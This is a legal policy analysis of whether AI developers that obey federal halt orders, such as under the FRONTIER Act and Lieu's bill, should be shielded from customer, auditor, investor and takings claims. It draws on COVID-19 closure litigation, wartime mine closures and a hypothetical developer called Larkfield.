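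The FRONTIER Act is riskier for small developers than Lieu's bill. The Act's halt power applies to any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, regardless of revenue. A young firm with a dozen large customers is more likely than OpenAI to have signed contracts that its customers wrote, and a single $10 million judgment could ruin the firm.

Lieu's bill would reduce overcompliance by excusing a trivial violation or technical defect if the firm corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Larkfield could cut off the users the order named, miss a few, and fix the mistake without a fine, so it would have less reason to disconnect everyone than Anthropic had in June. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent for halt orders, though it lets Commerce limit them to particular users, purposes or missing safeguards. Such narrow orders leave more customers connected, but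 they also create more opportunities for a cautious developer to cut off more than the order requires.

### Defending a customer's suit under these bills

A firm that obeyed either kind of order would have to rely on its contract terms and the general excuses in contract law. The FRONTIER Act would strengthen that defense in one respect, because an emergency order takes effect when Commerce serves it on the developer and remains "effective and enforceable" until it lapses, the Secretary rescinds it or a court sets it aside. If a court struck down the order in the fourth month, Larkfield could argue that until then the law had forbidden it to serve the broker. The broker might reply that an unlawful order never had any force. The bill prevents a court from reexamining a final order when the Attorney General sues to enforce it, but does not expressly do so when a customer sues for damages.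 Adding a sentence like the one on invalid orders in section 707 of the Defense Production Act would settle the question.

Another provision would hurt a firm that obeys anything less than a formal order. Under the FRONTIER Act, any federal official, including the President, may restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's own procedure. Any other restriction on that ground is "unenforceable", and the developer may sue to stop it, which protects developers from improvised orders. But suppose that a Commerce official calls Larkfield about such a risk and Larkfield shuts down within the hour, before any order arrives. The broker could cite the Act to argue that nothing compelled Larkfield to stop. A similar argument failed against the aircraft manufacturer in *Eastern Air Lines* because officials had the power to issue the orders they were hinting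 at. Commerce would have that power only if it followed the Act's procedure.

The exclusivity rule also creates a conflict between the two bills. It overrides any other law that does not expressly refer to it, and Lieu's bill does not. If Congress passed both as written, a developer that received a Homeland Security order would have to work out whether the order was enforceable. The department could argue that it was responding to an incident that had already happened, not to an imminent risk. That may be right, but it would be hard for a developer's lawyers to decide in an evening.

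A FRONTIER Act order would also give plaintiffs evidence, because it must describe "with reasonable particularity" the acts, practices or circumstances that created the risk. Contract law denies the usual excuse for not performing to a party whose own fault led to the order, and the broker could use the official description to argue that Larkfield was at fault. In June, officials explained their concerns to Anthropic verbally, so customers had no comparable document. The broker's argument would be stronger if Commerce had first offered Larkfield a chance to fix the problem, as the bill normally requires, and Larkfield had failed to take it.

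Customers might have to wait for this evidence. Commerce must publish final orders, with redactions for trade secrets and national security, but it need not publish provisional ones. Unless Larkfield showed it a copy, the broker could know as little about the order's scope for up to 45 days as Anthropic's customers did in June. Lieu's bill does not require publication, but it requires the company to notify each operator or user, as far as practicable, of the order and how it may affect them. Congress could easily add that duty to the FRONTIER Act.

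The FRONTIER Act would give Larkfield little support if it argued that federal law displaces the broker's claim because state contract law cannot punish a firm for doing what a federal order required. The Act displaces state rules on three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. It does not displace generally applicable state laws, such as contract and negligence law. The broker would also argue that Larkfield chose to guarantee the service and that no state required it to.

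Enacting either bill without a shield could leave some developers worse off, because it would make a halt order easier to foresee and so weaken the unwritten excuse for obeying one. Lieu's bill would require developers to maintain the technical ability to stop a model and cut off its users, and a firm that had built that ability would struggle to argue that a shutdown was unexpected. Developers could add an exception for halt orders to new contracts, but those whose customers had the bargaining power to refuse it would still bear the risk.

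### Why auditors get immunity and developers do not

The FRONTIER Act requires the largest developers to hire an independent verification organization, a private auditor licensed by the Commerce Department. The requirement applies to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Section 5(q) makes these auditors immune from suit for any loss that results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" in a model they assessed.

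The only exception is the one in the PREP Act, for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, and the bill cites that Act's definition. A plaintiff would face the same high standard of proof and a similar bar on demanding documents early. An auditor that followed its legal obligations and the department's guidance could not be found to have engaged in willful misconduct. The procedure is somewhat easier for plaintiffs than the PREP Act's, because they could sue in any appropriate federal district court and would not need a physician's affidavit or a panel of three judges. Unlike the PREP Act, however, the bill creates no compensation fund for people who lose the right to sue.

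Auditors can refuse to take part, while Larkfield must obey a halt order whether or not it has immunity, and this probably explains most of the difference in treatment. An auditor might earn $5 million a year for inspecting Larkfield. If Larkfield's model causes a disaster on the scale the bill covers, the claims could be many times that fee, and the victims' lawyers will sue everyone who approved the model. Few firms would apply for a license on those terms, and insurance might be unobtainable or cost more than the fee. The bill also requires a yearly report on whether enough auditors exist and what keeps others from entering the market, so its drafters evidently thought a shortage was possible. Congress had the same worry about vaccine makers in 2005.

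That reasoning supports some protection for auditors, though not necessarily this much. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, endorsed the bill because he wants a market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Section 5(q) rules out nearly all lawsuits over those outcomes. Accountability would have to come instead from the Commerce Department, whose rules must provide for revoking the license of an auditor whose approved models turn out to be too dangerous, unless the auditor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Revoking a license would penalize the auditor but would not compensate victims.

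The bill's sponsors have given the immunity little attention. Rep. Trahan's office describes the auditors' duties in its summary of section 5 without mentioning that they could not be sued. The bill's predecessor, a June 2026 discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, also shielded auditors from liability, as the privacy professionals' association IAPP noted in *A view from DC*.

The immunity in section 5(q) seems not to cover an auditor that causes a halt. An auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours so that the Secretary can consider an emergency order. Suppose that Larkfield's auditor misreads a test result and makes a referral, and Commerce halts the model for 45 days before anyone finds the mistake. Larkfield wants to sue the auditor for negligence over the lost revenue. There was no catastrophic risk to materialize,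 so the immunity does not obviously apply. The bill elsewhere lists "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" as a type of incident, which suggests that "materialization" means an actual disaster.

On that reading, an auditor could be sued for raising a false alarm but not for missing a disaster, which is backwards for a law meant to catch dangers early. The auditor's contract with the developer could limit the auditor's liability for false alarms, but the developer might refuse such a term, and the freight broker would not be a party to the contract. Extending section 5(q) to an auditor's good-faith referrals would solve the problem.

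The contrast could also matter in court. When the Tenth Circuit decided that the PREP Act bars contract claims, it reasoned partly that Congress knew how to exempt such claims and had not done so. A customer of Larkfield could likewise argue that Congress knew how to write an immunity clause, because it wrote one for auditors in the same statute, and that it left out developers and cloud providers. Section 5(q) would therefore make it harder for a judge to find an implied protection for obeying section 8.

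### The bills of November and December

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three newer proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act, which Trahan now sponsors without Obernolte, with a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3 (Targeted News Service). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

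The comparison by Hashim and colleagues mentions no protection for firms that obey a halt. This is weak evidence that the bills contain none, because a short newsletter article could easily omit such a clause. The main liability provision the article describes, in the SAFE AI Act, would instead make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If Larkfield's model broke into a bank's systems on its own, the bank could use this rule to sue Larkfield, but the freight broker could not, because its complaint is that the model did nothing for 45 days.

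Such a rule could still affect how quickly a developer obeys a halt order. Once Larkfield knows that its model is misbehaving, every further hour of service might add another victim with a claim. Larkfield would weigh those potential claims against what it might owe customers for stopping, and after a serious incident the claims could easily be larger. Liability for harm can therefore give developers some of the incentive to obey that supporters of a compliance shield want the shield to provide. The incentive is weaker when the developer thinks the risk behind the order is imaginary.

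The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released an outline of the bill in November. In the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs promised civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, and Rep. Don Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking comments on the text. Under the draft, the power to issue halt orders would begin almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months to start. Commerce could therefore halt Larkfield's model before most of the new federal safety rules applied to it. If the broker then claimed that careless testing had provoked the order, an arbitrator would have few federal rules for judging whether the testing was careful.

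Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. A refusal at that stage should produce far fewer claims than a halt, because customers don't yet rely on an unreleased model. Some claims could still arise if, for example, the developer had promised a cloud partner a launch date or rented computers expecting to sell the model by spring. But these companies would know about the approval requirement when they signed, and could make their contracts conditional on approval. Larkfield's freight broker had less reason to include such a condition, because it signed before anyone had proposed a halt.

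### Shields for harm that a model causes

Several other proposals concern liability for what a model does while it is running. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in 2025, was the first stand-alone bill to combine a conditional liability shield for AI developers with a duty to disclose how they train and specify their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senators RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). The shield would cover errors an AI product makes when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. Illinois SB 3444, which OpenAI backed, would also protect developers from claims for harm their models cause.

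The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has published a model bill that would instead impose strict liability on developers. A developer would have to pay for harm its AI system caused even if the developer had taken every reasonable precaution.

None of these proposals is aimed at claims arising from a halt. In the earlier example, a hospital uses Larkfield's model to check drug doses. If the model recommends a fatal dose, a shield like the one in the RISE Act might protect Larkfield, while under strict liability Larkfield would pay. If the government halts the model and a nurse then makes a dosing error that the model would have caught, the model has made no error and caused no harm in the ordinary sense. A court would probably decide that case under the contract and the general law of negligence, whichever proposal was in force.

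A compliance shield is therefore compatible with either approach. Congress could make developers strictly liable for harm their models cause and still protect them from claims for switching a model off when ordered. That combination has some appeal because it would give developers a financial reason to obey the order rather than keep running a dangerous model. If Congress instead combined a compliance shield with a shield like SB 3444's, Larkfield might escape both the bank's claim for the harm done before the halt and the broker's claim for the halt itself.

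The distinction also matters politically, because opponents of liability protection for AI firms are usually thinking of harm. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a set of comments on a governance blueprint, supports liability for severe harms with "no blanket safe harbor" and argues that this liability would give a developer's other duties their force. A clause limited to acts taken to obey a halt order is not a blanket safe harbor, but one that covered every claim "relating to" a halted model might come close, because it could extinguish claims for the harm that led to the order.

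### What companies and advocates have asked for

Public debate over these bills has mostly been about matters other than liability. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. Bullock wanted Congress to fix the draft and pass it (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026). The tech industry group NetChoice objected to the act's audits, saying they could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

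Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, responded to the next version with *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). In September, ARI (2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and other groups in a letter asking Senate leaders for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The letter does not address what should happen to the customers or partners of a company that the government shuts down.

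Anthropic, the one company known to have gone through such a halt, circulated its own draft bill to lawmakers, and *Politico* published a leaked copy in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. If he is right, Anthropic was more concerned with limiting the government's power to stop a model than with the cost of obeying.

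A liability shield limited to obeying an AI halt order has not featured in the main arguments over these bills, though someone may have published a proposal for one. Large developers may see little need for it, because their standard terms already defeat most customer claims. Smaller developers that had to promise uninterrupted service to win their first big customers have the most to gain, but they have less influence in Washington. Their customers also have a reason not to push for a shield, since under the July bills as written, a guarantee that covers a government halt would still have some legal force.

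## How courts handled customer, contract and investor claims after COVID-19

In March 2020, state governors ordered much of the American economy to close or stop serving people in person. Most businesses obeyed, but few were protected by statute from contract claims for doing so. The PREP Act could help a vaccine maker, but not a university that sent its students home. The resulting lawsuits are the largest record of what happens when firms obey closure orders without such protection, though several states later enacted it.

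### Contracts between businesses

In June 2019 the auction house Phillips guaranteed an art dealer, JN Contemporary Art, at least $5 million for a painting by Rudolf Stingel. Phillips was to offer it at a New York evening sale in May 2020, and JN borrowed $5 million against it. On March 14, 2020, Phillips postponed all its sales because of the virus. New York banned gatherings of 50 or more people two days later, and on June 1 Phillips ended the agreement.

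In *JN Contemporary Art LLC v. Phillips Auctioneers LLC* (2022), the Second Circuit held that the pandemic and the governor's orders allowed Phillips to terminate its contract to auction a painting. The contract permitted termination if circumstances beyond either side's reasonable control postponed the auction. Its examples included natural disaster, war and nuclear contamination, but not pandemics or government orders. Termination voided the guarantee and excused Phillips from all its duties. Phillips did not have to include the painting in its remote auction in July 2020, because it had promised to offer the work only in one particular sale.

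A developer could not count on such a generous reading. New York courts read these clauses narrowly, and a general phrase such as "circumstances beyond our control" covers only events similar to those listed. In 1987 the state's highest court refused to excuse a roller rink that could not renew the insurance its lease required, because the lease listed events of another kind, such as riots and strikes. In the Phillips case, the listed events all cause "large-scale societal disruptions" and are nobody's fault. A halt order addressed to Larkfield disrupts its customers but not society at large, and the freight broker will argue that the order was Larkfield's fault. If a clause names government action, as most AI companies' terms do, the developer need not show that the order resembles the other listed events, but it may still lose if the order was its own fault.

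The ruling is more helpful to developers on timing. JN argued that Phillips had broken the contract by postponing the auction before any order required it. The court answered that the auction would have been illegal two days later, so any harm from the early decision was too small to support a claim. A developer that shuts down after a telephone call, as Anthropic may have done in June 2026, could make the same argument if the letter arrives that evening, but not if it never arrives.

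*In re Hitz Restaurant Group*, decided in June 2020, excused a bankrupt Illinois restaurant from only part of its duty to pay rent. The restaurant had stopped paying and blamed the governor's March 16 order closing restaurants to diners. Its lease excused performance "prevented or . . . hindered by" government orders, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. The landlord argued that lack of money was no excuse and that the restaurant could have applied for a government-backed loan.

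The judge held that the clause plainly applied, but not to the March rent, which had fallen due before the order. He reduced the rent for April to June but did not cancel it, because the governor still allowed takeout and delivery. According to a summary by the legal research service midpage, the restaurant had to pay at least 25% of the rent for those months because it estimated that its kitchen and takeout service used a quarter of the floor space.

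*Hitz* is the most encouraging of these cases for a developer worried about its compute bill, because the order stopped the business that earned the restaurant's rent money but did not forbid the restaurant to pay rent. If Larkfield's cloud contract had the clause in the restaurant's lease, and a quarter of the rented machines could usefully run other models, Larkfield might owe about $62 million for the 45 days instead of $247 million. But CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI expressly keeps payment obligations in force, and a court would follow that wording.

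There is also reason to doubt that other judges would follow *Hitz*. Mayer Brown's *An Act of God, or Another Failing Restaurant?* (2020) points out that the landlord never used the restaurant's earlier missed payment to argue that something other than the order had caused its trouble. The law firm Goulston & Storrs suggested that a bankruptcy court may be more lenient with a struggling tenant than a state court, and that other courts might find that the order closed the dining room but did not cause the unpaid rent.

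These two outcomes were not typical. HHR Art Law's 2022 review of pandemic rulings found that force majeure defenses had failed in most cases, though many were still undecided. The outcome usually depends on a clause written years earlier for events such as hurricanes. This supports the case for a statute in one respect, since a statute would apply the same rule to every contract.

### Students who wanted their money back

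University students are a closer match for an AI developer's customers. They had paid in advance for a semester of classes, meals, gyms and buses when campuses closed in March 2020. They filed hundreds of suits, according to Bowditch's *Ongoing Battle Between Students and Universities Over Pandemic-era Campus Closures* (2024). Few had a signed contract that promised in-person teaching, so they relied on catalogs, course listings and the higher price of campus programs. Judges disagreed about whether these amounted to a promise.

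In *Fiore v. Univ. of Tampa* (2021), Judge Seibel of the Southern District of New York largely refused to dismiss the case, so the students could pursue their claim that the university had promised classes in person. The ruling did not award any refunds, but the university had to keep defending the case and bear the legal costs that immunity from suit exists to prevent. In 2023 the Eleventh Circuit, in an opinion by Judge Wilson, ruled for the University of Miami on both contract and unjust enrichment, which is a claim that the defendant has kept money it ought in fairness to return.

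Students added the unjust-enrichment claim because an excuse for not performing a contract does not determine who keeps the money. In *Dutra v. Trustees of Boston University*, a federal trial judge held that the emergency orders made in-person teaching illegal, which gave the university a complete defense to the breach-of-contract claim. He still had to consider the students' demand for some of their tuition back. They lost that claim because their expert had not measured the kind of loss they were claiming, which left them without usable evidence of what the university owed, according to Judge Gelpí (2024).

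Under the general rule in section 377 of the Restatement, when an outside event excuses one side, the other side can recover the value of whatever it has already handed over, less the value of anything it received. If the freight broker has prepaid for its 45 lost days, a valid excuse defeats its claim for $10 million in lost profit, but Larkfield may still have to return the $740,000. The wording of section 707 of the Defense Production Act might not bar this smaller claim, and there is a good argument that no shield should, because an order to stop the service doesn't justify keeping payment for days when Larkfield didn't provide it.

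Boston University spent an extra $52 million on remote teaching that semester, and it answered in the appeals court that it had suffered "financial loss rather than profit", as quoted in *BU Trustees Ask 1st Circuit To Affirm Pandemic Closure Ruling* (Mealey's, 2023). On this view, a school that lost money on the closure had not enriched itself and had nothing to give back. Larkfield could make a similar but weaker argument about its compute bill. The university's spending gave its students a substitute, with the same professors and full academic credit, while Larkfield's idle machines do nothing for the broker. If Larkfield moved the broker to an older model for those weeks, its case would be closer to the university's and it would owe a smaller refund.

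Students who sued over fees had a simpler complaint, because services such as campus buses could not move online. In July 2025, more than five years after the campus closed, the Florida Supreme Court voted 5–2 to let Anthony Rojas sue the University of Florida over fees for transportation, health care and athletics, according to WUFT's *Lawsuit against UF over COVID-19 shutdown moves forward* (2025). Lower courts had rejected a series of similar suits against other Florida schools. An appeals court had held that Rojas's contract was not specific enough to overcome the immunity that protects state agencies. The majority disagreed, saying that government contracts need not be more specific than other contracts. It did not decide whether the university owed refunds, and the university asked for a rehearing, as WUSF (2025) reported.

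### Shields passed after the campuses closed

Several state legislatures barred these suits against the universities after the closures, and in most cases after students had sued.

| State | When | What the law removed | What courts did |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina | July 2020 | Claims against the state university system over spring 2020 | An appeals court upheld it; the state supreme court split 3–3 |
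| Indiana | April 2021 | Class actions only | The state supreme court upheld it in 2023 |
| Florida | July 2021 | Most claims for tuition and fees | Three federal trial judges refused to apply it to existing claims |
| Massachusetts | August 2023 | Damages and refunds for spring 2020 | A federal appeals court upheld it in 2024 |

A law that cancels customers' claims after a firm has broken its contracts may be unconstitutional. Courts often treat an existing claim as property, so cancelling it may take property without payment or deprive the owner of it without due process of law. A state law must also satisfy the Contract Clause, which bars states from impairing the obligation of contracts.

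Indiana avoided most of these problems by leaving each student's own claim intact. Keller Mellowitz, a student at Ball State University, sued on behalf of all its students in May 2020. A year later the legislature banned class actions against universities for contract losses arising from COVID-19, and backdated the ban to March 2020. Justice Molter (2023) upheld the ban for a unanimous court in *Keller J. Mellowitz v. Ball State University*. Mellowitz owned only his own claim against the university, not a right to sue for other people. His Contract Clause argument also failed, because Ball State still owed him whatever it had promised.

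A ban on class actions can save a defendant a lot of money. The University of Notre Dame told the court that a class action had turned one student's $30,000 claim into a claim for over $100 million, and other Indiana colleges reported facing class claims larger than their endowments. Mellowitz replied that few students would sue alone, so the ban destroyed their rights in practice. Molter found no evidence of that in the record and noted that Indiana courts routinely hear individual claims of around $30,000.

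An Indiana-style ban on class actions would have little effect in an AI halt. Anthropic's business customers have already given up class actions in their contracts, and the freight broker's $10 million claim is large enough to justify its own lawsuit. The ban would mainly affect individual subscribers whose terms still allow class actions. Few of them would sue alone over about $120, so the ban would give the company something very close to immunity from their claims.

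Florida's statute *Immunity for educational institutions for actions related to the COVID-19 pandemic* (2026) goes much further. It protects a school from damages over "reasonably necessary actions" that the school took to comply with government guidance, and it treats teaching on campus as having been impossible while the school was taking those actions. Students cannot use catalogs or invoices to prove that the school promised in-person classes, and if an order required the closure, they must prove their case by clear and convincing evidence. The protection does not cover bad faith, malice, or losses that result solely from breach of "an express contractual provision allocating liability".

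The last exception would matter more for AI than it did for schools. Students rarely have a contract that says who pays if the campus closes, but a large customer of an AI developer may well negotiate one. If Congress copied Florida's wording, the freight broker would probably keep its $10 million claim, because Larkfield had expressly accepted the risk. That would uphold their agreement while still shielding Larkfield from claims by customers who never discussed the point. Well before any order, Larkfield's lawyers could check which contracts contain such a clause.

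Federal judges refused to apply the Florida law to students who had already sued. In the Tampa case, Seibel found that doing so would violate due process, according to the SDNY Blog. Ruiz (2022) reasoned in *Ferretti v. Nova Southeastern University, Inc* that any claim for breach arose when Nova closed its campus in March 2020, more than a year before the statute took effect. Under Florida law, a claim that has arisen is a vested right, and the legislature cannot abolish it afterwards, however good its reasons. The ban on using catalogs was a further problem because it removed the documents courts normally use to determine what a school has promised. Ruiz did not hold that Nova owed anything, and left it free to argue impossibility later. Howard (2022) also rejected retroactive use of the statute in *Allen v. Jacksonville Univ*.

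Massachusetts passed a similar law more than three years after its campuses closed. The First Circuit upheld it in *Dutra*, the Boston University case, after weighing the public interest behind the law, the students' reasonable expectations and the law's breadth. The students had to show that the legislature had acted irrationally. The law applied to a single semester, excluded bad faith, and protected only schools that had let students finish their courses remotely. Judge Gelpí thought the legislature could reasonably have wanted to relieve universities of the cost of obeying, and to make sure they "would not hesitate" to follow orders in the next emergency.

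That last reason is the main argument for a compliance shield, but Gelpí did not require evidence for it. He asked only whether legislators could have believed that the risk of lawsuits slows compliance. Boston University moved its classes online on March 16 without a shield, a week before the governor's order to close. Phillips also postponed its auctions early. Both had their own reasons to act because the virus threatened their staff and customers. A developer that thinks a halt order is mistaken has no such reason, so these examples show only that firms will close quickly without a shield when they share the government's alarm.

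The Florida and Massachusetts rulings are hard to reconcile, and Congress would probably benefit from the more lenient one. The Contract Clause binds only the states, and the federal due process test that Gelpí quoted requires "a legitimate legislative purpose furthered by rational means", which is much easier to satisfy than Florida's rule against abolishing vested rights. If Congress cancelled customers' claims a year after an AI halt, the law could well survive a due process challenge, though the customers might still argue that the government had to pay for the claims it had taken.

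North Carolina's law raised a different issue because it protected the state's own universities. The universities estimated that they could otherwise owe more than $260 million, according to the Carolina Journal. Their lawyer argued that a state can withdraw its consent to be sued at any time, an argument a private developer could not use. Carolina Journal's *Split state Supreme Court leaves ruling for UNC in COVID case intact* reports that Justice Anita Earls asked whether any contract with the state would be enforceable if that were true. The court tied in December 2024, which left the universities' victory in place but set no precedent.

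A statute passed before any halt avoids most of these objections. The freight broker has no claim for Congress to cancel, because Larkfield has not yet stopped the service. Ruiz noted in *Ferretti* that even the Florida law might be valid if a school used it in a future COVID emergency. Customers who sign after the statute takes effect can also plan for it, by paying less for a guarantee or keeping a second supplier. The statute would be less fair to the broker if it had signed a five-year contract the month before the law took effect, because Congress would be weakening a promise the broker had already paid for. Congress could reduce that unfairness by delaying the shield for existing contracts or letting such customers leave them.

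Liability shields that pass late also reward defendants for refusing to settle. The law firm Holland & Knight (2023) wrote that the Massachusetts law came "too little, too late" for schools that had already settled. Schools that had spent three years litigating against their students got full immunity. A developer that expected Congress to step in after a halt would have a reason to refuse refunds and wait.

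### Insurance mostly did not pay

Many closed businesses filed claims with their insurers. The University of Pennsylvania law school's Covid Coverage Litigation Tracker has recorded more than 2,000 suits over these claims. Insurers won the large majority of rulings on motions to dismiss, and did better in federal than in state courts.

Business-interruption policies usually pay for lost income when there is "direct physical loss of or damage to" the insured property. Restaurants lost the use of their dining rooms during the pandemic, but the rooms were undamaged, and most courts held that this was not a physical loss. Many policies also excluded losses from viruses. Coverage for closure by a public authority generally required physical damage to nearby property, so it did not apply either.

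Policyholders won some important cases. In December 2024 the North Carolina Supreme Court held, in *North State Deli v. Cincinnati Insurance*, that restaurants closed by government order had suffered a direct physical loss, because an ordinary policyholder would understand those words to include losing the use of the property. The restaurants' policies had no virus exclusion, and on the same day the court ruled against a retailer whose policy had one.

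Insurers don't need a virus exclusion to resist a claim over an AI halt. Neither Larkfield's servers nor the freight broker's telephones are damaged, and most courts would reject the claim for that reason alone. Cyber insurance is more promising, since some policies cover outages without physical damage, but insurers often exclude losses caused by a government order. After the pandemic, they also have a strong reason to write that exclusion clearly, because one order could produce claims from every customer of a model at once. Congress should therefore not assume that a liability shield merely moves losses from one insurer to another, since most customers may have no insurance that covers them.

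### Investors sued over what companies had said

The pandemic also raised the question of whether liability protection for a product covers what its maker tells shareholders. Emergent BioSolutions made the active ingredient for two COVID-19 vaccines, Johnson & Johnson's and AstraZeneca's, at a plant in Baltimore. In March 2021, news broke that workers had contaminated a batch of one with material from the other, ruining up to 15 million doses. In April, Emergent stopped making new material there at the Food and Drug Administration's request while inspectors examined the plant. Emergent's share price fell sharply.

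Emergent's shareholders sued for securities fraud, alleging that executives had praised the plant's readiness while knowing that it had serious quality problems. The PREP Act covers the kind of product Emergent made, so a patient injured by one of its doses would have had almost no chance of suing the company. But in 2023 a federal judge in Maryland allowed part of the shareholders' case to proceed, and the following year Emergent agreed to settle for $40 million.

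Because the case settled, no appeals court ruled on it, so it is not firm authority that the Act's "all claims for loss" could never reach investors. It does illustrate the usual division between losses from a product's use and losses from company statements. The shareholders complained that they bought overpriced stock because of what executives had said, which could happen without anyone being vaccinated. A halt statute that protected everything "relating to" the order could blur that division.

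Emergent stopped production publicly, but a halt order may be secret, which makes the disclosure problem harder. Suppose Commerce uses an unpublished provisional order under the FRONTIER Act to stop all of Larkfield's work on its next model, which no customer has seen. Nothing goes offline, so nobody outside notices. Three days later, Larkfield's chief executive tells investors that the model is on schedule.

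That statement could be fraud, though silence might not have been. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a pure omission cannot support a claim under the main antifraud rule, even if a regulation required disclosure. An omission creates liability only if it makes something the company did say misleading. Larkfield's safest course is to say nothing about the next model, which is difficult in a meeting where every investor asks about it. Its risk-factor statements present the same danger, because a warning that the government "could" halt a model is misleading when the government already has.

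Larkfield would also have trouble raising money. If a company sells shares while it knows something important that buyers don't, it risks a fraud claim, and executives who sell their own shares risk prosecution for insider trading. If the order arrived during a funding round, Larkfield would need permission to tell the investors, or it would have to postpone the round. For a firm that owes $247 million for 45 days of idle machines, a postponement could be more dangerous than any customer's lawsuit.

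Existing securities law only partly addresses secrecy. A Securities and Exchange Commission rule keeps classified information out of public filings, but a letter from the Commerce Department may be confidential without being classified. The Commission's rule on cyberattacks is a better model. A public company must normally report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, but the Attorney General can delay the report for 30 days, and then for longer, by certifying that disclosure would endanger national security or public safety. Congress could adopt the same procedure for halt orders. It would protect a company that stayed silent at officials' request, but not one that lied.

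Directors face less risk of liability than the company does. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess decisions that directors make in good faith and on reasonable information. The rule covers the decision to obey an order and harder choices, such as whether to challenge it in court or to cut off more users than it names. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, also lets a company's charter protect directors from paying damages for carelessness alone.

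The directors' main legal risk comes from their conduct before the order. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, regulators grounded the fleet in March 2019, at enormous cost to the company. Shareholders sued the directors on Boeing's behalf, and in 2021 a Delaware judge allowed a claim that they had failed to set up any real system for overseeing safety. The case settled for $237.5 million. The board was at risk because of that alleged failure, not because it obeyed the grounding. Larkfield's directors would face the same scrutiny of how they had monitored the company's main model.

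### Claims that never reached a judgment

Published rulings are a poor guide to what these closures cost, because most of the student decisions concern whether a case could proceed, and many of the cases that did proceed ended in a settlement. The University of Chicago agreed to pay $5 million to students who wanted tuition refunds, according to The College Fix. A settlement amount reflects the cost of defending the case and the chance of losing as much as the merits of the claim.

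Many universities also refunded unused housing and meal charges in the spring of 2020 without a court order. Florida's later immunity law did not include closures of housing and dining halls among its protected actions. Landlords deferred rent, and suppliers gave credits to customers they hoped to keep. Databases of court opinions omit these voluntary arrangements and so overrepresent disputes serious enough to lead to a lawsuit. Larkfield would have the same commercial reason to compensate the freight broker, because it wants the broker's $6 million a year in business back when the order lapses. A statute that barred the broker's claim would not prevent a voluntary payment.

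Molter wrote in *Mellowitz* that the court had no way to tell whether the students who had not sued were deterred by the cost or satisfied with their online classes.

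## Who pays for the losses: takings claims and compensation funds

A compliance shield would end the freight broker's suit against Larkfield but leave the broker with a $10 million loss. The broker might then ask the government to pay, since the government ordered the halt. The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and owners can sue for that compensation in the Court of Federal Claims. These suits usually fail when the government has closed a business without taking it over, so Congress may need to create a compensation fund.

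### The order that closed the gold mines

In 1942 the United States was short of copper and of skilled workers to mine it. On October 8 the War Production Board issued Limitation Order L-208, which gave all but the smallest gold mines 60 days to stop everything except maintenance. Officials hoped the miners would move to copper, but few did. The order stayed in force until June 30, 1945.

In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Supreme Court reversed a Court of Claims ruling that the government owed six companies compensation. Justice Burton reasoned that the mine owners' losses were "incidental" to the wartime regulation of scarce resources. He noted that the government had not occupied or used the mines, and had not forced anyone to sell equipment or change jobs.

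Seven years earlier, in *United States v. Pewee Coal*, the Court had made the government pay for a coal mine it had seized to prevent a strike. Justice Harlan, dissenting in the gold case, thought the gold mine owners had the same right to payment, because the difference between seizing a mine and ordering it closed was a formality. He wrote that L-208 was the only order of the war that by its terms shut down a lawful and productive industry. The government had wanted the mines to stop and the miners to leave, and the order achieved both without a seizure.

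A halt order is very similar. The Commerce Department wants only to stop Larkfield's model, not to run it, so Larkfield could repeat Harlan's argument almost word for word. But Larkfield's case is weaker in one respect, because a halt order depends on an official finding that the model is dangerous, and nobody thought the gold mines were. Courts have long allowed governments to destroy diseased cattle, or a house in the path of a fire, without paying the owner.

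Three other mining companies lost even in the Court of Claims, because they could not show that they would have kept operating without the order. Larkfield would have the same difficulty if the incident that provoked the order had already driven its customers away.

Congress did not help the mine owners much either. In 1943 the Senate passed a bill to give them relief from their creditors, similar to the relief Larkfield would want from its cloud provider, but the bill died in a House committee. Several later bills to compensate the owners also failed. In 1952 Congress gave them extra time to sue, and the government estimated that losing the suits would cost it $30 million to $60 million.

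The law has changed since 1958, but the changes don't help Larkfield much. Under *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), a court weighs a regulation's economic impact, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A 45-day halt is short by comparison, and a developer that raised money after Congress created halt orders would have difficulty arguing that it didn't expect one.

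### Contracts that an order makes worthless

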